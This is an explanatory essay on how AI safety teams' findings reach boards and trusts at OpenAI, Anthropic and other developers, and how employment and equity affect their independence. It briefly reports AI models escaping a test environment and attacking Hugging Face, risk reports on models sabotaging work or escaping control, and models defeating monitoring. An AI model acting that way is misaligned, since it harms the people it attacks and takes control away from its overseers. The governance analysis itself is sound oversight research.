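# Reporting lines from AI safety teams to independent oversight bodies, and the effect of employment and equity on their independence

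## What a reporting line is and what makes a safety team independent

A reporting line connects an employee to the person or body that sets their work, hears the results and has a say over their job. Companies that develop large AI models employ safety teams to study, test or reduce the risks of those models. An oversight body (a board of directors, a board committee or a trust) sits above management and should step in when management takes an unacceptable risk. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how the safety team's findings reach it and who controls the team members' careers.

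Two weeks before a release, a safety team might find that the new model will, under some conditions, help a user with a dangerous task it should refuse. The team writes this up for its manager, who reports to the executive responsible for the release. Even if everyone is honest, the finding can seem less serious by the time it reaches the directors. The manager asks for one more test before alarming anyone. The executive decides that an existing filter covers the problem. The directors then read one line saying that the company found some safety issues and dealt with them. The executive may well be right about the filter, but the directors have no way to tell whether she is.

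Safety staff do different kinds of work, and the chain matters more for some of it. Researchers study how models behave and why. Other staff run safeguards: they train the model to refuse certain requests, or operate the filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Both groups gain from sitting close to the engineers who build the models, and colleagues can rerun an experiment or watch a filter fail. Judging whether the safeguards suffice for a release is another matter. The product there is an opinion, and it is useful only if people who cannot redo the work can rely on it. It may also be an opinion that costs the boss a launch. Independence therefore matters most for an assurance team, meaning employees who check whether safety work and controls are adequate but do not build or run them. (Research is not immune, since a manager can still decide which questions get money.)

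### The information problem of boards

A board can replace the chief executive, but it relies mainly on the chief executive's staff for information. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is the principal, legally responsible for overseeing risk, and the executives are its agents, who do the risky work and write most of what the board reads about it. Many directors work part-time. A head of research whose career benefits from a launch has a reason to play down the risks and may tell directors what they want to hear. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues this without data on how often it happens at AI companies.

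Schuett distinguishes two things a board needs to know. The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, tells the directors how large the risk is. Someone outside management has to tell them how far to trust that estimate, including whether the method behind it is flawed. More reports from the same executives would therefore not solve the problem.

The timing of board meetings makes this worse. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, recommends that directors meet the head of internal audit without management present at least once a year, and its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) describe quarterly sessions as leading practice. Quarterly sessions are about 13 weeks apart, so if release dates are set without regard to the board's calendar, a session will fall within any given two-week window about 15% of the time. A reporting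 line that works only at scheduled meetings would usually miss the case above, so someone on the safety side needs the right to contact a director between meetings.

### Functional and administrative reporting lines

People whose job is to check on management often have two reporting lines. The functional line runs to whoever sets their mandate, receives their findings, and approves their appointment, removal and pay. The administrative line runs to whoever handles daily matters such as budgets, expenses and office administration.

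The standard example is internal audit, the company function that assesses risk management and controls. IIA-Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Reporting Line* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the head of internal audit reports functionally to the board's audit committee, through its chair, and administratively to the chief executive. Reporting directly to the chief executive gives the head of internal audit the rank to challenge other executives.

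The split is imperfect because whoever controls a team's budget also controls what it can examine. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the standards for audits of government bodies, counts administrative direction by the audited body's management as a threat to an internal auditor's independence. The IIA, by contrast, calls an administrative line to the chief executive leading practice. The two positions are compatible because GAO asks auditors to weigh threats and add safeguards, and does not treat every threat as disqualifying. For AI safety teams, GAO's caution seems the better guide, because safety tests can use a lot of computing power and an executive who allocates it as a routine budget matter also decides which tests the team can run before a release.

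### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors use "independence" in two senses. A person is independent in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, when nothing compromises her professional judgement. She is independent in appearance when no circumstance would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that her judgement was compromised.

A researcher who owns a lot of company stock may still report a dangerous behaviour honestly, which makes her independent in fact though not in appearance. Another researcher may appear independent because she has no visible tie to the company, yet soften every finding because she is friends with the head of product. Outsiders cannot see people's motives, so rules on independence have to rely on circumstances such as who pays a researcher, who decides her promotions and whom she reports to. These rules will disqualify some honest people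 and approve some who are easily influenced. Auditors accept such errors because the alternative is to take each person's word.

GAO lists seven kinds of threat to independence, and several fit safety teams closely:

- In a self-review threat, people assess their own earlier work, as when a team designs a filter and then certifies that it is good enough.
- Undue influence covers outside interference with pay, promotion or the content of a report.
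- A structural threat arises when the checkers sit inside the reporting line of the area they check, which is the position of the safety team in the opening case.
- Bias from political, ideological or social convictions is a threat as well, and it cuts the other way. A researcher who thinks that nobody should release models of this kind may overstate a finding as readily as an executive understates it.

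A review by someone who did not do the original work, which GAO suggests as a safeguard, might address bias, whereas a direct line to the board does not.

The IIA describes a case similar to the opening one. A head of audit reports administratively to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which also reports to that officer. The IIA lists this as a situation that may impair independence, regardless of the auditor's personal integrity.

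### The three lines model

Large companies outside AI commonly use the three lines model to divide these roles. In the version that the IIA published in 2020, people in the first line deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. People in the second line oversee those risks by providing expertise and by monitoring and challenging the first line. Both of these lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which sits outside management and gives the board independent assurance about the work of the other two.

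The origins of the three lines model are obscure. Regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022). On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced its 2020 paper with a new statement but kept the model's core (IIA, *Statements of Position*). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the same structure with more on coordination and independence. *The Three Lines in 2026* (Protecht, 2026), a commentary from a seller of risk software, finds no material change.

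AI companies did not build their teams around this model, so any placement is approximate. In the table below, the rows on research, product, legal, risk management and audit staff follow Schuett's 2022 paper. The rows on safeguard and evaluation teams apply the IIA's definitions to work that AI companies typically do.

| Team at an AI company | Typical work | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Research and product teams | Train models, launch products | First |
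| Safeguard teams | Train models to refuse, run misuse filters | First |
| Evaluation teams | Test models for dangerous capabilities, challenge release plans | Second; first if the tests are simply a step in building the product |
| Risk management | Draft risk policies, monitor how well they work | Second |
| Legal and compliance | Interpret rules | Second if they only advise; first if they decide |
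| Internal audit | Check whether all of the above is adequate | Third |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | Give a further opinion | External, beyond the three lines |

Most of what people call "the safety team" therefore belongs to the first or second line. Schuett would keep technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams out of the second line where possible, noting that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. The third line, internal audit, was mostly missing when he wrote his 2023 paper. He found no public sign of an audit team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though Google's parent company, Alphabet, had one. In the opening case, then, an evaluation team makes the finding, a first-line executive decides what to do about it, and nobody has the job of telling the directors whether that decision was based on a sound assessment.

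The IIA's 2020 paper states that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". The reason is that people in these roles help to make management's decisions. The IIA accepts that a chief risk officer may still have a direct line to the board, and notes that the law requires such arrangements at some financial institutions, to secure a degree of independence. But a safety team that helps to design the safeguards and also briefs the directors is still part of management, so the directors need somebody else to judge whether those safeguards suffice. The IIA applies the same rule to internal audit, which should decline to give assurance on anything it runs or has recently run.

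The model is common. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of the 14,518 internal audit professionals said that their organisation followed it, although a survey of auditors will miss companies that have none. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That sample is small, and the survey measured perceived risk, not actual risk.

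Schuett also reviews criticisms of the model in banking. Some critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people making the profits and come to share their appetite for risk, or lack the skill to challenge them. Others say that several layers of checkers let everyone assume that somebody else is in charge. Schuett thinks these are faults of implementation that don't discredit the model. That may be so, but the model is then a vocabulary for sorting roles, with little evidence that it works as a remedy.

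### Four questions about any safety team

To judge how independent a safety team is, it helps to ask who receives its findings unedited, who can dismiss its members, what form their pay takes, and who controls their access to information. Titles and organisation charts show little about a team's independence.

The most important word in the question about findings is "unedited". Boards sometimes ask why the head of audit cannot report to management and just brief the directors on matters of interest. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) answers that without a direct line, the directors have no assurance that the view they get is unbiased. Management may still see a finding first, and the IIA thinks it usually should, because managers can correct errors and start fixing problems. But management should not be able to change the conclusion or stop it from reaching the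 directors.

Who can dismiss a team's head shows whether the team really reports to the board. The IIA warns that if senior management could fire the head of audit without input from the board, people may conclude that he reports to the board "in form but not substance". The same reasoning applies to reassignment, a stalled promotion or the dissolution of a whole team. It also applies to the team's other members, because a rule that protects only the leader leaves the researcher who wrote the finding unprotected.

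Pay matters to independence because employees of AI companies often hold equity (shares, options or other claims whose value rises and falls with the company's). If they leave, they normally lose any equity that has not yet vested, or become theirs under the grant's schedule. Government auditing standards treat a direct financial interest in the audited body as a self-interest threat. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example that someone enrolled in a federal small business loan programme should not audit that programme. A safety researcher whose savings depend on a successful launch has a much larger stake in the launch than most borrowers would have in the audit.

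Access to information limits what the other three can achieve. Schuett repeats a criticism from the banking literature that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The IIA adds that senior managers who restrict an auditor's access may be hiding their worry about a risk from the board. An AI company could withhold, for example, the final version of the model, its training records, computing power for tests and the release date from its safety team. A team that first sees the finished model three days before launch may have very little to tell a director, even if its members have protected jobs, fixed salaries and a way to contact her directly.

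## How safety findings reach the top of AI companies today

Several AI companies have published rules for judging a model's risks before release. Because the rules name the people who decide, we can trace a finding like the one in the opening case from the test to the board and ask who could stop or change it at each step. But the rules are the companies' own promises, and outsiders can rarely check whether a particular finding went through the published process.

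### The path of a finding at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the reporting route for findings about risks that could kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A finding about a lesser harm, such as bad advice to a user in distress, need not take this route.

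At OpenAI, employees first run automated tests on a new model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from several departments, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. The SAG can also ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, employees write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, further testing or stronger protections, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides.

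The table follows these steps. Its entries on managers are inferences, because OpenAI's published decision-making rules do not mention edits to a draft.

| Step | Who acts | Who can stop or change the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and Capabilities Report | Employees who run the tests | Their managers |
| Judgement on capability | SAG | The SAG's chair, who has the final word within the group |
| Safeguards Report | Employees who work on the protections | Their managers |
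| Recommendation on release | SAG | The SAG's chair |
| Decision on release | Chief executive or designee | The same person, who may reject the recommendation or act without one |
| Review | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and full board | The executives, who supply the reports that the committee asks for |

Below OpenAI's board, only the chief executive or his designee can block a release. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster", since leadership may decide without it. The chief executive can therefore release a model before the SAG has finished its work, and the framework does not require anyone to tell the directors. One argument for this rule is that without it, the SAG could hold up a launch by failing to meet, a power nobody meant to give it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, which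 has drawn criticism.

The SSC, a committee of directors, may review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But directors can ask about a disagreement only if they know about it, and the answer comes from the executives whose decision they are reviewing. Schuett's principal-agent problem therefore remains at this last step, even though the published powers are strongest there.

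OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports that the SAG receives and of the group's reasoning. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The researcher in the opening case could therefore learn that the SAG had advised against a release and that the chief executive had gone ahead anyway. She could also report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's general policy on raising concerns. But the framework allows the chief executive to overrule the SAG, so she could not report that as a breach, even though it is the event the directors would most want to hear about.

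OpenAI later added a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses a much lower bar for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and refers back to the 2025 rules on who decides about releases. Under the framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, also oversee these risks for EU purposes. Both they and the SSC see material changes to the framework.

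The same document also covers possible safety incidents after testing. An employee, a user or an automated monitor can raise one, and staff then follow an internal response plan to judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The public description does not specify at what severity, if any, anyone must notify the SSC, though executives may well tell the committee about a serious incident within hours.

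### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024), its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was therefore helping to lead a review of his own company's safeguards. But the committee also included five senior employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, so for a few months the people in charge of safety work served alongside directors, though their boss was there too.

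In September 2024 the SSC became what OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) calls an independent board oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other listed members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and the employees were no longer listed. The change made the committee more independent of management but further from the people who do the tests, because company leadership now briefs it on the safety evaluations of major models. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, but didn't say who picks the representatives or whether executives attend.

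The directors' personal links to safety staff did not last either. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from preparedness to other research in July 2024, John Schulman of alignment science left in August, and Lilian Weng of safety systems left in November. Within six months of the committee's creation, three of its five original employee members had left the jobs that had put them on it. A director who had come to trust one of them would have had to build that trust again with a successor.

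The 2024 announcement gave the SSC, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It was unclear whether the committee could do this alone. The 2025 framework did not clarify this, as it let the committee review decisions and the board reverse them.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general oversee charities in their states and could have fought the plan in court, but they let it go ahead on several conditions. When the directors of the business make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's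 mission, not stockholders' returns. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can itself require protective measures, including halting a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the business, but he may observe the business's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

Under these conditions, Kolter, the chair, no longer depends wholly on what management puts in his committee's briefings, and he hears the commercial discussion without having a duty to the stockholders. But he gets the same papers as the other directors. If a manager has already cut a finding to a single line, as in the opening case, Kolter reads that same line. None of the conditions gives a safety researcher the right to send him a report.

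Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, along with the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. He could make good use of an unedited report, since he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, figures he calls subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

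An expert director eases one part of the information problem because he can see what is missing from a summary, ask for a test that nobody ran, and recognise a weak argument for a filter. He may also know whom to call. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives. If so, safety staff and directors do talk outside the formal chain. But such contacts depend on who knows whom and are hard to verify, and Christiano himself asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

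### Who runs safety work at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed the start of its reporting chain more often than the end. In April 2025, the head of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had just left that post for an internship on another team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread the preparedness work over several teams. By December, OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, offering a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new head would work in the Safety Systems organisation, develop threat models, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed further safeguards.

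In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

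The merger may help research and safeguard teams by letting them see new models earlier. It is harder to defend for evaluations used to decide whether a model is ready. An executive responsible for both research progress and safety tests has to settle conflicts between them, and she can do so before the SAG sees a report. Government auditors would count this as a structural threat to independence, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that Glaese has softened a finding.

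A month later, the *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagreed about whether the preparedness team still existed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the report and then added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told her publication, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. According to OpenAI, research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

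Both sides agree that senior people inside existing teams now own separate areas of risk. The number of managers between testers and the top of the company has probably changed little, because the head of preparedness already sat inside Safety Systems. But OpenAI may have lost somebody whose job is to look across the areas. Its own framework describes why this matters: a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone for long periods might defeat the monitoring that the company relies on to contain every other risk. The person who owns cyber risk and a colleague who studies autonomy might each rate such a model as manageable if they looked only at their own area. The SAG is supposed to consider the risks together, but it works from reports that others write, so it needs someone below it to notice the connection.

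### Anthropic's officer, board and safety committee

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 text, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, decided together whether to proceed. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision, the underlying report and internal reviewers' comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

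On paper, this took an unedited finding further than OpenAI's rules do. The directors and trustees got the reviewers' objections without having to ask, and before the company acted. But the decision did not need their approval. A director who read an alarming comment the day before a launch would have had to persuade her colleagues to intervene; otherwise the launch would go ahead.

The policy also let employees anonymously report suspected noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to notify the board promptly if the breach posed a material risk. Complaints about the officer's own conduct went to one or more directors instead. An employee might hesitate to take such a complaint to the officer himself, who in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. In all other cases, the officer, a member of management, judged whether the matter was serious enough for the board.

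Anthropic has since built the policy around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers that its models pose. In a trial run in 2025, Anthropic's researchers wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control, and concluded that the risk was very low but not zero. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in such arguments, reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report.

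The stress-testing team comes close to an assurance team, but its members still worked for Anthropic, under managers who had a stake in its findings. Publication partly offset this, because a manager who toned down the internal review would have risked an embarrassing contrast with METR's, and any director could read the criticism in full. This safeguard works only for reports the company decides to publish.

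Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The LTBT appointed both men to the board, so the committee includes no founders or investor representatives. Neither man comes from AI research. Narasimhan will know from the drug industry about holding back a product because of trial results, but both men need someone else to tell them whether a test of a language model was sound. OpenAI's committee, which includes Kolter and Christiano, is better able to judge that itself.

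### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the LTBT as an independent body of five trustees who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The LTBT does not manage the company or approve releases. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither management nor stockholders normally choose them. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

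The trustees' power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that earns nothing and is used mainly to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, confirms that the trust can generally do this for a majority of the board. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Trustees who learn of a dangerous finding can urge the directors to act and replace them if they refuse, though two weeks before a launch, urging is likely to matter more.

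Holding a majority of board seats also does not always give a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the LessWrong forum by the user loops (2026) on 7 October 2026, a few weeks before the filing, listed who had elected each director. The board had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and investors had elected one director. The trust held the other four seats, but one was vacant, so its directors had three of the six votes. The company's charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split along those lines over whether to release a model.

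The rules for overruling the trust have also changed, and they are harder to establish. Originally, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by writers who had worked on the trust with the company, presents this power as a failsafe for investors. A post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the required majority and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026 loops found no clause in the charter that let stockholders override the trust. Any such clause would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public then.

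The share sale moves much of this power from investors to the founders. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Kaplan, who was Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, is one of the seven, so he will help elect members of the board that received his reports.

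Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says the number of these shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. On his reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Until then, it looks most useful against outside investors who want a faster release, and least useful if the founders want one and their staff agree. He adds that the trust seems designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its formal powers partly support this view, since they cover who sits on the board and not any model.

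Founders also keep some influence over the choice of directors. Because the trust controls a majority of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from having an independent nominating committee, a requirement that keeps management out of choosing directors. Anthropic gave the trustees that control to check management, but The Standard reports that the company is using the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee.

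### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At the other large developers, the published reporting routes mostly end below the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a finding has to pass through two organisations before it reaches a director who answers to stockholders. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council review the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Schuett found that Alphabet also has an internal audit function, which could in principle report to the directors on whether the councils do their job.

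Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require further protections or approve the model. This resembles the middle of OpenAI's chain, but without a separate recommendation like the SAG's beforehand or a committee like the SSC afterwards. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 assigns each risk to a particular employee. This makes it clear who has to fix a problem, which helps with the diffusion of responsibility that critics of the three lines model complain about, but it doesn't give directors a second opinion on whether the problem has been fixed.

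These texts describe the arrangements of 2025, and a company's actual practices can be better than those it publishes. An Alphabet director, for example, could ask for the DeepMind councils' papers. Still, the three companies' published rules give less detail than OpenAI's or Anthropic's on how a safety researcher's finding would reach an independent director.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

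All these routes depend on the body at the end being able to act on what it hears. OpenAI's board tested that ability in November 2023, before the SSC existed. A nonprofit board of six controlled the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered them in their duties.

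*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. The board removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. By his account, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was the only member of management who knew of Altman's dismissal in advance. The board made her interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees, including Murati, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. On 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay.

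The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but it could not stand by its decision without losing most of the organisation it was supposed to oversee. About 96% of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Only about thirty people did not sign, so many of the safety staff probably did. The signatories also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

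The directors' public complaint was about candour, meaning the quality of the information that reached them. They named no dangerous model or test result, so the episode should not be read as a board receiving a safety finding and failing to enforce it. Fan and Nguyen cite one source who attributed the conflict to a difference of culture, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercial growth and Sutskever and his allies favouring the nonprofit's mission. The board had prepared almost nobody inside the company and gave employees little reason to take its side. A board with a documented finding, and safety staff willing to stand behind it, might have fared better, though one case is not enough to tell.

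The SSC's current power is also smaller than the power to dismiss the chief executive. When a committee asks for another two weeks of testing, nobody loses their job and the company stays intact, so employees and investors have much less reason to revolt. The attorneys general made this power a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, which should make it awkward for executives to ignore. If the chief executive refused to comply, however, the directors would again have to threaten dismissal, and when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a revolt by employees and investors led to his reinstatement. At Anthropic, if thezvi has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could overrule the trust by a vote, without needing to threaten to leave.

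## Proposals for a direct line from safety staff to a board or trust

With a direct line to safety staff, a board facing a dangerous model could act on evidence that the chief executive has not filtered. Such a line would probably not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that a later independent review blamed Altman's dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not on concerns about safety. Some writers propose protecting a company's existing safety groups, while others propose adding a new team to check them. The European Union and the White House have also obtained promises of board-level reporting from AI companies, though these promises leave most of the design to the companies.

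### Caputo's independent agency inside the company

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, starts from a circular arrangement at OpenAI. The board should be able to check the chief executive, but it relied on the preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for information about risk. The chief executive appointed the SAG's members and chair after only consulting the board, and the company's published rules protected neither group from removal. If the preparedness team saw a danger and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing. The SAG's members also had little time to gain experience because they served one-year terms.

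Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, borrows his remedy from the independent agencies of the US government. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve could overheat the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. Several rules make this difficult. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the Fed covers its costs from interest on government securities, so it does not depend on Congress for money. Caputo would protect OpenAI's preparedness team and SAG in similar ways:

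- The board would ratify appointments instead of just giving advice on them.
- Members would have removal protection.
- A fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for both groups, so that opposing the chief executive would not threaten anyone's livelihood.

The protected groups would report directly to the board. Caputo thinks Anthropic and Google DeepMind could create similar groups, but he still wants outside regulation because even well-protected ones might fail.

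Some of his facts are out of date. He feared that OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure would weaken oversight by its nonprofit board. Instead, the OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, and the SSC can now halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports. OpenAI has also divided the preparedness team's areas of risk among several leaders.

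Caputo's main observation is less out of date. OpenAI's 2025 framework still lets leadership appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the chief executive or his designee still decides on releases. OpenAI has strengthened the top of the reporting chain, which Caputo considered insufficient by itself, but has largely kept the appointment process he objected to.

His comparison of the SAG to the Fed is weak in one respect, because a Fed governor has one job, while the SAG's members are company leaders who also work in other departments. Even if a rule protected a member's SAG seat, the chief executive could still cut her department's budget or pass her over for promotion. Board ratification would be easier to adopt, but it only helps if the directors know the candidates well enough to reject one.

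### Schuett's internal audit team

Schuett would leave the existing safety staff under management and add an internal audit team that reports to the board. He argues that the team would find weaknesses in risk management before they hurt anyone, give directors a view of the risks that does not come from the executives, show outsiders that the company follows good practice, and give employees somewhere to report misconduct.

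In Schuett's example of misconduct, which resembles the opening case, an engineer thinks that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to an internal auditor, who does not report to the research lead. Because the auditor is also an employee, the engineer could share the details without leaking confidential information. The auditor could then take the matter to the board. Schuett admits that internal auditors do not usually have this role.

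He suggests a small team of a head of audit and two full-time auditors, growing to between three and five over two years. The team would have the right to read documents, attend meetings and question staff, and would tell the board if anyone refused. It might recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a safety policy to see whether anyone notices. If the head of audit concluded that executives had accepted too much risk, she would raise it with them and, if that did not resolve the matter, would have to go to the board.

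Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and costs money, and he says it should be only one of several defences. Its value also depends on finding people able and willing to spot bad practice, and he doubts that anyone has all the qualities he lists. Auditors from other industries might underestimate the stakes, while AI governance experts who retrain as auditors might misjudge what is politically feasible inside a company.

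The evidence is also thin. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but none of these is the benefit Schuett expects at an AI company. He also cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, in which 86% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team, but the survey didn't test whether such teams work.

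Schuett expects a single audit to take two to four weeks, so in the opening case, a team that started when the researcher made her finding might well finish after the launch. He also advises against tying audits to the release schedule. The auditors would be most useful if they had already examined how the company tests its filters, because they could then tell the directors on the first day how far to trust the executive's claim that the filter covers the problem.

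### Who does the auditing and what they can see

Schuett's auditors are employees, but an outside firm could also do the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to staff it, including an in-house team and an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company, can follow up a problem for months and keeps sensitive material inside the company's security systems, but outsiders may still feel that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's technology and needs access to its secrets. It also has a conflict of interest if it sells the company advice or software.

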